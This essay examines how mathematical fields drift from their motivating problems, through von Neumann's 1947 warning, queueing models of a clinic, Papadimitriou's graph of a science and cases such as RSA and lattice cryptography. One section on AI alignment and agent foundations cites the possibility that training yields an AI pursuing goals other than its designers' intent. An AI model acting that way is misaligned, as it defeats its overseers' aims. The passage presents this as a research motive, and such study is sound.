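# How mathematical research degenerates when it is cut off from its motivating problems

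## What it means for mathematical research to lose its problem

Most formal research begins with a motivating problem, a question from outside mathematics such as how many telephone lines a town needs or whether a machine can draw sensible conclusions from what it knows. Researchers describe the situation in symbols, prove theorems about the description, and try to apply the results to the original question. In some fields, researchers keep proving theorems long after anyone last applied one to that question. Drift is the gradual replacement of the motivating problem by questions that arise inside the formalism. Degeneration is the state in which a field keeps producing results that help neither its motivating problem nor any other. In *The Mathematician*, John von Neumann (1947) warned that a subject far from its empirical source is in danger of degeneration, and critics have made similar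 complaints about mathematical economics, operations research, logic-based AI and, most recently, mathematical theories of how to make advanced AI safe.

### Validity, relevance and idealization

A theorem is valid when its conclusion follows from its assumptions. It is relevant to a problem when its assumptions fit the situation, and its conclusion bears on the question, closely enough for someone who has the problem to use it. A proof establishes only validity, because relevance depends on how the assumptions compare with something outside the proof. A referee can confirm that a theorem about queues is valid without knowing whether its assumptions fit any real queue.

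Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who founded the computer science department at New York University's Courant Institute, made this point in a 1962 essay, "The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics on Science". *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind* (Glasner, 2019) quotes the essay at length. Schwartz compared mathematics to a computer, which carries out a foolish instruction as faithfully as a wise one, so someone has to choose the assumptions "from a larger point of view, invisible to mathematics itself". His example was the hydrogen atom. A mathematician needs a good deal of functional analysis to solve the Schrödinger equation for it, yet that equation leaves out spin, magnetic and relativistic effects, and the corrected equation only approximates a field theory that physicists understood poorly. Physicists know this and do not take the equation's finer technical features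 too seriously. Schwartz thought mathematicians lacked this habit of doubt, and that the labour of applying a theorem makes people overlook whatever is not one of its variables. One of Glasner's readers replied that the fault lies with people who misread their models and not with mathematics. That may well be right, but it does not affect the distinction between validity and relevance.

Research usually loses its relevance during idealization, the deliberate simplification or distortion of a system to make it tractable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* separates Aristotelian idealization, which strips away properties that seem not to matter (a planet becomes a moving position), from Galilean idealization, which introduces something false, such as frictionless ice or an all-knowing consumer. Neither makes a theorem invalid, but whether a theorem about frictionless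 ice is useful on a real rink depends on what happens to its conclusion when friction is added back. In 1991 the philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed a condition for this, that as the real system comes closer to the ideal system, its behaviour must also come closer to the ideal system's behaviour. If this condition fails, the ideal system may behave quite differently from even the real systems that closely resemble it.

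### A clinic with infinitely many doctors

Suppose a clinic has three doctors. On average, ten patients arrive each hour and a consultation lasts fifteen minutes. The manager wants to know how long patients wait. A mathematician assumes that patients arrive independently and at a steady average rate, that consultation lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short ones, a few very long), and that the doctors see people in order of arrival. A textbook formula gives a mean wait of about 21 minutes. The manager objects that patients arrive in groups, off the bus, and that consultation lengths look nothing like that distribution.

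The objection is fair, and the mathematician sets to work on it. With three doctors the equations soon become difficult, because each patient's wait depends on everybody ahead. So the mathematician lets the number of doctors go to infinity. Now each patient sees a doctor at once, no visit affects any other, and results come quickly. If patients arrive independently at rate λ and each busy doctor finishes consultations at rate μ, the number of patients in the building settles into a Poisson distribution with mean λ/μ, here 10/4 or 2.5, whatever the pattern of consultation lengths. More theorems follow, on patients who arrive in groups and on arrival rates that change through the day. The theorems are all true, but none contains a waiting time, because with infinitely many doctors nobody waits. The question that prompted the generalization is no longer part of the model, and the manager still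 does not know how long patients wait.

Laymon's condition holds in this case, at least under the simple assumptions. The mean wait falls from 21 minutes with three doctors to about 3 with four and under 1 with five, so the real system approaches the ideal one as doctors are added. But the result still does not apply with three doctors, because that system is too far from the ideal.

A model can be taken to infinity and still address the manager's problem. Queueing theorists who study hospitals let the number of patients grow along with the staff. Write R for λ/μ, the average number of doctors that the patients would keep busy. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and colleagues, 2016) builds on a rule that sets the staff at s = R + β√R, where β is a fixed safety margin. As s grows, the doctors become busy almost all the time, yet the probability that a patient has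 to wait, which is what the manager cares about, tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1 that depends only on β. For the invented clinic β is about 0.32, and the limiting formula gives a chance of waiting of roughly 66 per cent, against 70 per cent from the exact formula for three doctors. The paper extends the rule to nurses and beds together and applies it in two hospital case studies. Even the model in which nobody waits can be useful. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) uses it to study how many remote operators a fleet of driverless cars would need when jobs arrive in large batches, as the clinic's patients do off the bus. The paper analyses infinitely many servers first and then works back to a finite number.

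The assumptions still have to be checked against the clinic itself. An external check is a test of a formal result whose outcome the theorists do not control, and for a clinic it can be as simple as timing patients' waits. *Using the Integration of Discrete Event and Agent-Based Simulation*, a study of an orthopaedic outpatient department, compares simulated with measured waits. In one consultation session, the average wait was 124 minutes in the model and 122 in the records. Such agreement shows that the model reproduces the clinic as it now runs, but predicting the waits under a new schedule would be a harder test.

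Researchers have also argued over the practical relevance of queueing theory. It grew out of the design of telephone systems, but some seventy years later Hamdy Taha (1981), in *Queueing Theory in Practice*, wrote that its many results for idealized systems had apparently been less useful for other real problems. Jack Byrd (1978), in *The Value of Queueing Theory*, had gone further and judged implementations with documented savings "few if not nonexistent", drawing on stories of students who tried to apply the models to real systems. Peter Kolesar (1979), in *A Quick and Dirty Response to the Quick and Dirty Crowd*, answered that a visit to a two-clerk bookstore would make almost any technique of operations research look useless. His objection is reasonable, because a test is informative only where the theory had some chance of helping, and a lack of published savings is weak evidence that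 nobody saved anything. Green and Kolesar (1987), in *On the validity and utility of queueing models of human service systems*, provided more useful evidence from police patrols in New York City. They found that a model's accuracy depended on its technical assumptions, but also on how firmly managers controlled the system and whether it had adequate resources, which theorems about queues could not have shown.

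### Three outcomes of abstract work

Abstract work can help the problem it started from, as the square-root staffing rule does, or it can help a different one. Von Neumann gave the examples of differential geometry and group theory, which mathematicians developed with no application in mind. Both became very useful in physics, by his reckoning after a decade in one case and a century in the other. A field that drifts from its original problem has degenerated only if its work helps no problem at all. If a computer scientist later used the infinite-doctor theorems to estimate how many records sit in memory at once, the theorems would be useful even though the clinic's manager had gained nothing from them.

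Nobody can apply this classification with certainty at the time. An observer fifty years into that century of waiting would have seen a subject with no application and could easily have written it off. At most, anyone can establish that the research has helped nothing so far. How long to wait is then a practical matter, which usually depends on when the motivating problem has to be solved. A clinic that has to fix its rota by spring cannot count on a use that turns up in a hundred years, especially if that use is in physics.

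None of this applies to pure mathematics that never had an outside problem, such as the study of primes out of curiosity. Such work has its own standards, and rigour is only one of them. Terence Tao's *What is good mathematics?* lists twenty-one qualities, including insight, taste and depth, and application to other fields is a single entry. Pure mathematicians can also persist with a problem of their own. Endre Szemerédi proved a conjecture of Erdős and Turán that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs of every length. But Erdős and Turán had also wanted better numerical bounds for an older theorem, and Szemerédi's proof could not provide them because it relied on that theorem. Others kept looking for proofs that would. A pure field can still stagnate by its own standards, and Tao describes one that grows "increasingly ornate and baroque"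 without any sense of progress.

*The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) defends pure mathematics by arguing that if funders pay only for work with an identifiable payoff, they will get shallower mathematics that is also less useful in the long run. That may be true, but the argument is about what a whole community produces over generations, and it gives no reason to expect a particular theory to help with a particular problem. Elegance gives no such reason either, since beautiful mathematics need not serve any useful purpose, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) tells students. Mathematicians who ask for money or attention because of an outside problem have accepted that problem as a standard for judging their work.

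### Alignment, agent foundations and deconfusion

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. In *2018 update: our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explained why this might be difficult by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it produced people who use birth control and want things that were merely correlated with spreading genes in the past. Training might likewise produce a machine that scores well on its designers' goal while pursuing another. Soares was writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks smarter-than-human AI is a likely cause of human extinction, if extinction happens. The motivating problem is therefore practical and has a deadline, though nobody knows the date.

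Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized reasoners and decision-makers, pursued in the hope of making advanced AI safe. Shallow Review's *Theory* lists agency, the strength of optimization, decision theory and abstraction among the field's topics. *My research agenda in agent foundations* includes the questions of how to tell whether a machine-learning system contains an agent, and whether a powerful optimizer's effects could stay within a limited domain. Textbook decision theory describes an agent that stands apart from its environment and can think about all of it, but a real machine is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world. MIRI's researchers call the resulting problems "embedded agency". Working on them removes an idealization, the opposite of what happened at the invented clinic.

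Deconfusion is research that aims to find concepts clear enough to state a problem and work on it. Soares described it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and used infinity as the example. If eight plus infinity is still infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that eight equals zero. Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century removed the puzzle by treating two collections as the same size when their members pair off exactly. Adding eight members to an infinite list therefore leaves its size unchanged, and subtraction of infinite sizes has no general definition. In *Pre-paradigmatic*, Dovetail explains that a group in agent foundations frames so many of its problems as deconfusion because the field has no agreed concepts or methods yet.

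All this makes it easy for the work to drift. A clinic manager can time the patients, but the systems that agent foundations studies do not yet fully exist. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Alex Altair writes that the field studies a real phenomenon by almost purely mathematical means, that nobody can experiment on powerful agents before they exist, and that building one to find out would be too dangerous. Altair also holds that current models do not display the phenomenon, and that researchers already have the information they need and lack only the understanding. As a precedent, Altair cites Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without running experiments. Soares had similarly conceded that, for the time being, people must judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations.

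A long comment under Altair's post disputes that checks are so scarce. The commenter argues that humans are generally intelligent and partly agent-like, that current models are easy to question, and that if a theory of agency applies to neither, there is little reason to trust it on the first dangerous system. The commenter adds that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that happens to formalize cleanly. The objection has become stronger as models have improved. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the growing deployment and abilities of autonomous AI agents among the past year's main changes. The objection does not fully defeat Altair's reply, because a theory could fit today's agents and fail on stronger ones. But today's agents still provide a check that theorists do not control, since they would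 at least have to explain why their theory failed on them.

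## Von Neumann's account of how a mathematical subject degenerates

Long before agent foundations existed, people worried that a theory will go wrong if little outside it can correct it. Von Neumann gave the classic account of how this happens to mathematics in *The Mathematician* (1947). He starts with where mathematical ideas come from, then discusses how mathematicians choose their problems, and ends with what happens to a subject when nothing outside it influences that choice.

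### Where mathematical ideas come from

The essay's main examples are geometry and calculus. Geometry began as an empirical study of space and stayed connected to experience after Euclid gave it axioms. Mathematicians long doubted his fifth postulate, which governs parallel lines, and von Neumann thought they singled it out because it alone involves the whole infinite plane, which nobody can experience. Felix Klein settled the logical question by redefining a few basic concepts so that a piece of Euclid's own plane became non-Euclidean. But which geometry describes the world was a question for physics, and general relativity changed the answer. Calculus also had practical origins. Johannes Kepler wanted the volumes of kegs, and Isaac Newton needed a mathematics of motion. For more than 150 years after Newton, nobody had a rigorous version of calculus, but mathematicians still did first-class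 work with it.

After that, von Neumann argued, a subject starts to develop independently. Abstract algebra and topology have few ties to experience, and the infinite sizes of set theory have hardly any. Mathematicians in such fields choose problems and judge success mainly by aesthetic criteria. They like a problem that is easy to state but very hard to approach until a surprising turn makes it easy. If a proof is long and complicated, they want a simple principle that explains why.

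Von Neumann's own career fits the first half of this account. In *Parallels and Divergencies*, Rédei traces his work on operators to quantum mechanics, his ergodic theory (how a system behaves on average over a long time) to statistical mechanics, and his game theory to economics. Rédei contrasts him with the logician Kurt Gödel, who seldom took problems from the sciences. Gödel's major results of the later 1930s concerned the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, two questions about infinite sets that the 1947 essay lists among those far from experience. Yet von Neumann evidently did not think that distance from experience made work bad, since in 1939 he urged the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to get Gödel out of Europe and called him the only living mathematician who was absolutely irreplaceable.

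### The freedom to leave a problem

Physicists care about elegance too. According to von Neumann, a theory in physics succeeds if a simple scheme covers many phenomena, including some unknown when the scheme was devised. Physics differs from mathematics in where its problems come from. Usually an experiment contradicts the accepted theory, as Albert Michelson's did before special relativity. Less often two accepted theories contradict each other, as special relativity and Newton's theory of gravity did before general relativity. Because such a contradiction "must" be resolved, most physicists work on the same one or two topics. The topic was quantum theory in the 1920s and early 1930s, and elementary particles and the atomic nucleus from the mid-1930s.

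Von Neumann's essay links the breadth of mathematics to the mathematician's freedom to turn to something else when stuck. He thought a good theoretical physicist could still have a working knowledge of more than half of physics, but doubted that any living mathematician had much familiarity with more than a quarter of mathematics. He saw a danger that mathematicians would follow the line of least resistance. If each researcher takes the nearest question that looks solvable, their work goes in different directions, and after a while people in the same subject have little use for each other's results. He compared such a subject to a stream that, far from its source, divides into many insignificant branches, and he feared it would end as a "disorganized mass of details and complexities".

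The mathematician Armand Borel thought this underestimated the discipline within mathematics. Borel (1983), in *Mathematics*, argued that a new theory often has to show its value by solving old problems, which limits a mathematician's choices much as experiments limit a physicist's. His example was Galois theory, which determines when the solutions of an equation can be written with ordinary arithmetic and roots. Borel gave four reasons why mathematicians find it beautiful. It answered an old and important question, reached far beyond that question, opened new paths across mathematics, and rests on a few elegant principles, which is the only purely aesthetic reason of the four.

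Borel's point seems right, but he conceded that mathematicians can still drop a hard problem and that some do follow the easy path into trivial work. He trusted that a reaction would always come because one always had, though he admitted that he could not fully explain why. His check is also limited when research began with a problem from outside mathematics. A new theory of queues could solve several old problems in queueing theory without helping the clinic's manager work out how long patients wait.

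### Two exceptions, a warning sign and a remedy

Von Neumann thought that a mathematical subject far from experience can stay healthy if neighbouring subjects have closer empirical ties, or if people with exceptionally well-developed taste influence it.

The later history of Szemerédi's theorem on evenly spaced runs of whole numbers illustrates the first condition. According to Tao, Hillel Furstenberg found a new proof through an analogy with ergodic theory, and the method then led to many theorems that still had no elementary proof when Tao wrote in 2007. Tao also notes that a theorem of von Neumann's was an early example of one of the main ideas in this work. A question about whole numbers thus benefited from a neighbouring subject that had grown out of the physics of gases, but nobody had to return to the physics because everything Furstenberg borrowed was already mathematics.

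Borel's example of Heinz Hopf fits the second condition. Hopf often chose the first special case in which the known methods failed, and several of these cases later proved fundamental, even though his definition of mathematics as "the art of finding problems that one can solve" sounds like a policy of least resistance. But people recognized his taste largely by how well his problems turned out.

Von Neumann treated a change of style as a warning sign. A subject's style is usually classical at first, and "when it shows signs of becoming baroque, then the danger signal is up". He did not define "baroque". He wrote that examples would be easy to give but too technical for the occasion, so he named no field that had degenerated. The only remedy he offered was to return to the source and bring in "more or less directly empirical ideas". He was convinced that mathematics had always needed this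 to stay fresh and always would.

In *The Role of Mathematics in the Sciences and in Society*, a speech at Princeton, von Neumann (1954) sounded more relaxed than he had in 1947. He said that mathematics usually becomes useful thirty to a hundred years after its discovery, and that nobody directs the process. Borel quoted the speech against the earlier warning. The two are compatible up to a point, because mathematicians may need ideas from experience without choosing their problems for usefulness. But von Neumann also credited much of the success of science to people who relied only on intellectual elegance, the kind of guidance he had worried about in 1947.

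### Stagnation for other reasons

Tao describes five imaginary, deliberately exaggerated fields. The first is ornate and baroque, and people in it refine results for their own sake. The second is full of astounding conjectures that nobody has any hope of proving, and the third solves unrelated problems by makeshift methods. The fourth keeps recasting old results in more and more technical frameworks without a breakthrough, and the fifth keeps polishing the proofs of its classics. All five look busy and successful in the short term. Tao thinks such fields go wrong because they pursue one or two mathematical virtues and neglect the rest. He thinks contact with other fields or sciences, together with respect for more than one idea of good mathematics, usually corrects this.

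Distance from experience plays no direct part in this explanation. Consultants who solve one factory's problem after another with unrelated tricks would be very close to experience and would still fit Tao's description of a field with no unifying theme. Staying close to experience therefore does not guarantee that a field stays healthy, even if distance is a risk.

The Russian algebraic geometer Igor Shafarevich made a more sweeping complaint in *On Some Tendencies of Development of Mathematics*, an essay first published in Germany in about 1973 and reprinted as Shafarevich (2003). Remizov (2025), in *Remembering Igor R. Shafarevich*, quotes it at length. Shafarevich wrote that mathematics grows like a crystal or spreads like a gas until something outside stops it, whereas a living organism keeps its form and sets its own boundaries. He concluded from more than two thousand years of history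 that mathematics cannot formulate its own aim and has to take one from outside. He refused to take it from practical applications because he did not believe that a lower, material activity could justify a higher one. He looked to religion instead, as the Pythagoreans had.

Shafarevich therefore agreed with von Neumann that mathematics needs something from outside, but disagreed about what. He also predicted that without an aim, mathematics would perish in the next generation, drowned in a flood of publications. The publications did multiply, but mathematics survived, and much of the progress on Szemerédi's theorem that Tao describes happened in those years. Mathematicians apparently do not need to agree on an ultimate purpose as long as they share some good problems. Shafarevich's complaint has more force against a theory that started with an outside aim, since researchers cannot tell from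 its theorems when they have lost sight of that aim.

### Papadimitriou's graph of a science

In *Database Metatheory*, a talk to the leading conference on database theory, the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou (1995) turned an idea similar to von Neumann's image of the stream into a rough model. He started from the historian Thomas Kuhn's view that a natural science enters a crisis when too many observations conflict with its accepted framework. Computer scientists study things that people build and keep changing, and Papadimitriou thought they had no fixed reality that could contradict their theories in this way. He therefore offered another account of how a crisis begins, which he called plausible without claiming that it was convincing.

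Papadimitriou pictured an applied science as a graph. Each point is a unit of research, such as a person, a paper or a subfield, and a line between two points means that one influences the other. Each unit also has a position somewhere between practice and theory. In a healthy science, most units belong to one large connected piece that stretches from products to abstract theory, and most theory is a few steps from practice. In a crisis, the average unit has as many lines as before, but the graph has mostly broken into separate pieces. Theorists pose and answer their own questions, which take them further from the original motivation, and practitioners stop paying attention even to results they could use. Papadimitriou warned that nobody may notice for a long time, because each unit's surroundings look much the same as before.

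A small invented example shows how this can happen. Eight units are numbered from 1 (a commercial product) to 8 (pure theory), and the links 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6, 5–7, 6–8 and 7–8 join them in a ring, so every unit has two links. Units 3 and 4 then stop working with units 5 and 6, and the links 3–4 and 5–6 replace 3–5 and 4–6. Later a theorist in unit 5 runs an experiment with unit 4, which adds the link 4–5.

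| | Before the split | After the split | With link 4–5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links in total | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Average links per unit | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Pairs of units with a path between them | 28 of 28 | 12 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Steps from unit 8 to unit 1 | 4 | no path | 5 |

Every unit still has two links after the split, so counting each researcher's collaborators or citations would not reveal it. The theorists might even feel better connected, since units 5 and 6 used to be three steps apart and now work together directly. One new link is enough to rejoin the two halves, which fits Papadimitriou's advice that theorists should do their own experiments, but the halves would then be connected only through that link.

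Unit 8 stays equally abstract throughout and loses touch with practice only when the path through its neighbours breaks. The graph makes von Neumann's first exception more exact by replacing simple distance with the length and number of paths to practice. It also allows for free exploration, which in modest amounts adds points and lines to empty parts of the graph. Papadimitriou thought exploration became harmful when it grew out of proportion to building models, proposing solutions and analysing them. He expected the ideas that would end a crisis to develop in reasonable isolation, among people who still kept the connection to practice in mind, and he did not want theorists simply to follow current applied research during one.

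The small example treats influence as mutual, but often it is not. Looking back over fourteen years of his conference, Papadimitriou judged that database theorists responded quickly to changes in practice but had a mixed record of influencing it. The relational model, which stores data in tables, had changed practice enormously, and more than twenty design tools used some of the theory of how to organize the tables. But most products had adopted only the simplest solutions for controlling simultaneous transactions. A field can therefore keep taking its topics from practice while few practitioners use its theorems. Papadimitriou's evidence was informal. He counted conference papers by topic, which shows what was in fashion, but he did not measure the links in his graph.

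### Can anyone recognize a dead branch in time?

The fate of recursive queries disappointed Papadimitriou most. Such a query repeats a step until it finds nothing new. For example, it can list all of a person's ancestors by looking up the person's parents, then the parents' parents, and so on. Theorists studied these queries through a logical language called Datalog, and the conference had ten papers on them in 1986 and fourteen in 1987. By 1995 no database product used the field's best ideas for running them. Three years later a standard collection of readings, edited by Michael Stonebraker and Joseph Hellerstein, stated that nobody had found any practical applications of the theory.

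Hellerstein later changed his mind. In *The Declarative Imperative* (2010), he described seven years of using languages based on Datalog to build network routing protocols, file systems and web crawlers. A web crawler follows links from page to page much as the ancestor query goes from parent to parent. Many of the programs were orders of magnitude shorter than conventional ones, and he called the old arguments against recursion short-sighted. But he admitted that the critical software for managing large graphs on the Web was still written in conventional languages. *Raqlet* (2025) described recursive queries as increasingly important and as a key to the complex logic of modern applications.

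Papadimitriou was right about the products of 1995, but that did not mean the branch was dead. It revived mainly because the Web gave programmers very large networks to search. A theory can therefore come closer to practice because practice has changed, which theorists can hardly predict.

This case concerns usefulness, but von Neumann's warning sign concerns style, so Szemerédi's original proof is a better test of it. Tao calls the proof remarkably intricate and hard to understand, so it might well have struck a reader as baroque, yet a lemma from it found a great many uses in graph theory and elsewhere. Von Neumann, however, had in mind the style of a whole discipline, not of one proof. But he gave no way to measure that style, and impressions of it are unreliable, as Carl Ludwig Siegel's alarm over abstraction in the 1960s suggests. Tao thinks many mathematical qualities are hard to measure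 precisely except with hindsight. Von Neumann's sign would also miss the dry, theoretical field Tao describes, which keeps unifying old results and is hardly baroque.

Von Neumann's remarks on elegance suggest a more usable sign. He accepts a long argument if a simple principle explains its complications, so specialists could ask whether a field's new results still follow from a few principles or need more and more special cases. They could answer this at the time, at least roughly. But this test would detect only mathematical disorder, so it would miss the tidy but unhelpful theorems about infinitely many doctors.

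### Does distance cause the decline?

The essay names no degenerate field, so it gives no example of a subject that declined after moving away from its empirical source. Geometry and calculus are good evidence that mathematical ideas often come from experience, but they do not show that a subject decays without it.

Other explanations fit the same pattern. Papadimitriou said theoretical computer science was in trouble partly because people seemed to have made all the easy observations and applied all the ready-made techniques, while the big problems remained. If a subject runs out of accessible questions, researchers will turn to remote variations and their results will matter less, so distance and decline will appear together without one causing the other. Going back to the source would then help only if it had new problems, as it did for recursive queries once the Web existed. Decline may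 also cause distance, since practitioners have little reason to keep reading work that no longer helps them.

Von Neumann's exceptions make his claim difficult to test. A defender can attribute the success of any remote subject to its leaders' taste, unless there is a way to assess that taste before the results come in. A fair test would follow many fields over several decades and record whether their paths to practice disappeared before or after their results got worse. It would also compare equally abstract fields with and without applied neighbours. Papadimitriou's graph suggests what to count, but someone would still have to decide what makes a result worse.

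The more plausible part of the argument is that mathematicians working far from experience are freer to leave a hard problem, though they need not do so. Klaus Roth and many others, for example, spent years on what became Szemerédi's theorem, although nothing outside mathematics required it. A good problem within mathematics can keep a field together, but cannot bring researchers back to an outside problem they have left.

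## Abstract mathematics that proved useful later

Mathematicians who doubt von Neumann's warning usually point out that physicists and engineers have repeatedly needed theory that someone had developed decades earlier for other reasons. Two cases from physics and two from cryptography are especially good evidence.

### Geometry and groups in physics

In 1854 Bernhard Riemann gave a lecture at Göttingen on the foundations of geometry. He described a space of any number of dimensions by a rule for the length ds of a very small step, ds² = Σ gᵢⱼ dxᵢ dxⱼ, in which the coefficients gᵢⱼ may vary from place to place. On a flat sheet the rule is Pythagoras's theorem, ds² = dx² + dy². On a sphere of radius 1, with latitude θ and longitude φ, it becomes ds² = dθ² + cos²θ dφ², because a degree of longitude covers less ground near the poles. The curvature of the space can be calculated from these coefficients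 alone, without reference to any surrounding space. By 1900 Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had turned such calculations into a systematic method. Albert Einstein learned it from Marcel Grossmann, and in 1915 he published equations that relate the curvature of space and time to the matter and energy in them. His rule for ds² differed slightly from Riemann's, since in relativity ds² can be negative.

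A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a sphere, in which doing one after another gives a member of the collection and every operation can be undone. Évariste Galois used groups around 1830 to study equations. In 1896 Georg Frobenius began the theory of their representations, the ways a group can act on a space of vectors. The physicist Eugene Wigner applied this theory to atoms in 1926 and 1927, after John von Neumann pointed him to the papers of Frobenius and Issai Schur. If rotating an atom does not change the laws that govern it, the states that share an energy must form a representation of the rotation group. For the orbital motion of an electron, the basic representations have 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on dimensions. Physicists therefore know, before solving the atom's equations in detail, that states come in sets of these sizes and that a magnetic field can split a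 set of three into three levels.

### Number theory in cryptography

The two cryptographic cases are stronger evidence against the warning, because number theory seemed to have no prospect of use. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the Cambridge number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found any "warlike purpose to be served by the theory of numbers or relativity", and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would for many years.

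In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, an encryption method based on a theorem Leonhard Euler had published in 1763. Let φ(n) be the number of integers from 1 to n that share no factor with n except 1. Euler proved that if a is one of these integers, then a raised to the power φ(n) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For example, if n = 3 × 11 = 33, then φ(n) = 2 × 10 = 20. The recipient publishes 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 secret. To send the message 4, the sender divides 4³ = 64 by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient divides 31⁷ by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which is the original message. This works because the two steps together raise 4 to the power 3 × 7 = 21, which is the same as multiplying 4 by 4²⁰, and by Euler's theorem 4²⁰ leaves remainder 1. An eavesdropper who can factor n can work out the secret exponent, so real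 systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

Clifford Cocks had found essentially the same method in 1973 at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which kept it secret until 1997. So 33 years after Hardy wrote, number theory had a use of the kind he had ruled out, though that gap arguably fits his phrase "many years". Relativity and quantum mechanics, which he thought almost as useless, contributed to the physics behind atomic weapons much sooner. In 1932 the Polish cryptologist Marian Rejewski had already used a theorem about groups of permutations to work out the wiring of the German Enigma machine, but Hardy could not have known about this.

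Hardy's claim that beautiful mathematics is useless was also more cautious than people remember. He wrote that this might change with time, and that nobody had foreseen what groups would do for physics. According to the notes to an annotated edition of the *Apology*, he thought that such mathematics happened to be useless, not that it had to be, and he was wrong only about how likely applications were and how soon they would come.

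The fourth case began with Hermann Minkowski's *Geometry of Numbers* of 1896. A lattice is a regular grid of points generated by adding and subtracting a few basic steps. Minkowski wanted to answer questions about algebraic numbers and whole-number formulas, and proved that a lattice must contain a point, other than the origin itself, fairly close to the origin. In n dimensions, the distance is at most √n · D^(1/n), where D is the volume of the lattice's basic cell. For example, the steps (26, 27) and (15, 16) generate a lattice in the plane whose cell has area 11. Minkowski's bound is then about 4.7, though both steps are more than 20 long. Three of the first step minus five of the second gives (3, 1), which is about 3.2 from the origin.

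Finding nonzero lattice points close to the origin is easy in the plane but appears to be very hard in several hundred dimensions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed how to build cryptography on that difficulty, and in 2005 Oded Regev proposed a scheme that hides a secret in linear equations with small errors added. Recovering the secret amounts to finding a lattice point close to a given point. The American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, issued in 2024 to resist quantum computers, develop this idea. Minkowski's bound and its refinements help cryptographers estimate how short a vector an attacker would have to find.

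The length of the wait in each case depends on where one starts the clock.

| Use | From an early result | From a later key step |
|---|---|---|
| General relativity, 1915 | 61 years (Riemann, 1854) | 15 years (Ricci and Levi-Civita, 1900) |
| Groups in quantum physics, 1927 | about 97 years (Galois, about 1830) | 31 years (Frobenius, 1896) |
| RSA, 1977 | 214 years (Euler, 1763) | 1 year (Diffie and Hellman's idea of a public key, 1976) |
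| Lattice standards, 2024 | 128 years (Minkowski, 1896) | 19 years (Regev, 2005) |

Von Neumann's figures of a decade for geometry and a century for groups fit if geometry is given a late starting date and groups an early one. The later steps in cryptography started from a practical problem rather than from abstract mathematics. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman wanted people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and this led cryptographers to search through number theory.

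### Wigner and Flexner

Wigner's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960) turned cases like these into a general argument. Wigner was struck that mathematical laws are accurate far beyond the observations that suggested them. Newton could check his law of gravity to about 4 per cent, but it later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. Mathematicians choose their concepts largely for their beauty and for the clever arguments they allow, so Wigner saw no obvious reason why the same concepts should describe nature so well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Applicability of Mathematics in Physics* quotes his conclusion that this usefulness borders on the mysterious and has "no rational explanation". It also quotes David Hilbert, who said in 1919 that for the present one must accept the match between mathematics and matter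 like a miracle.

Abraham Flexner, who founded the institute in Princeton where von Neumann worked, argued in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939) that most of the discoveries that had benefited people came from researchers driven by curiosity. He gave Guglielmo Marconi little credit for radio, because James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz had already done the essential work without any use in mind. His mathematical examples included non-Euclidean geometry and group theory. Backreaction's *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (2012), a blog post about the essay, quotes his admission that letting researchers follow their curiosity would "waste some precious dollars" and release some harmless cranks.

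Neither essay shows that any particular abstract theory will be useful. Wigner wrote that physics uses only a fraction of all mathematical concepts. Flexner, like *The Wandering Must Continue*, defended free inquiry for its overall benefits.

### Siegel's letter and what followed

Abstract methods can also prove useful within mathematics. Serge Lang's *Diophantine Geometry* (1962) studied whole-number and rational solutions of equations using the new methods of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Louis Mordell, who had proved the original form of one of the book's main theorems, complained in his review, *Diophantine geometry* (1964), that a reader would need "the patience of Job, the courage of Achilles, and the strength of Hercules". He compared himself to Rip Van Winkle, who woke after a long sleep to an unfamiliar civilization. But most of his complaints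 were about exposition, and he granted that the new geometry had produced important theorems, some of them hard to prove otherwise.

Carl Ludwig Siegel, another great number theorist whose work the book generalized, went much further. In a letter to Mordell that year, he compared Lang to a pig rooting up a beautiful garden and predicted that mathematics would perish before the end of the century unless someone stopped the trend towards "senseless abstraction", which he called the theory of the empty set. Thirty years later, Lang published the passages in *Mordell's review, Siegel's letter to Mordell, diophantine geometry, and 20th century mathematics*, along with a history of what the methods had achieved. Lang was a party to the quarrel, but other mathematicians can check the theorems and dates.

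According to Mordell, Harold Davenport challenged Helmut Hasse in the early 1930s to give a concrete application of abstract algebra. Hasse responded with a theorem about a class of cubic equations in two variables. If the solutions are counted among remainders on division by a prime p, with one extra point "at infinity" included, the total differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p. In 1974 Pierre Deligne proved a generalization to equations in more variables, using the very abstract geometry that Alexander Grothendieck had developed. His result also settled a concrete problem of the kind Siegel admired, Srinivasa Ramanujan's 1916 conjecture about the size of the coefficients in a particular infinite series.

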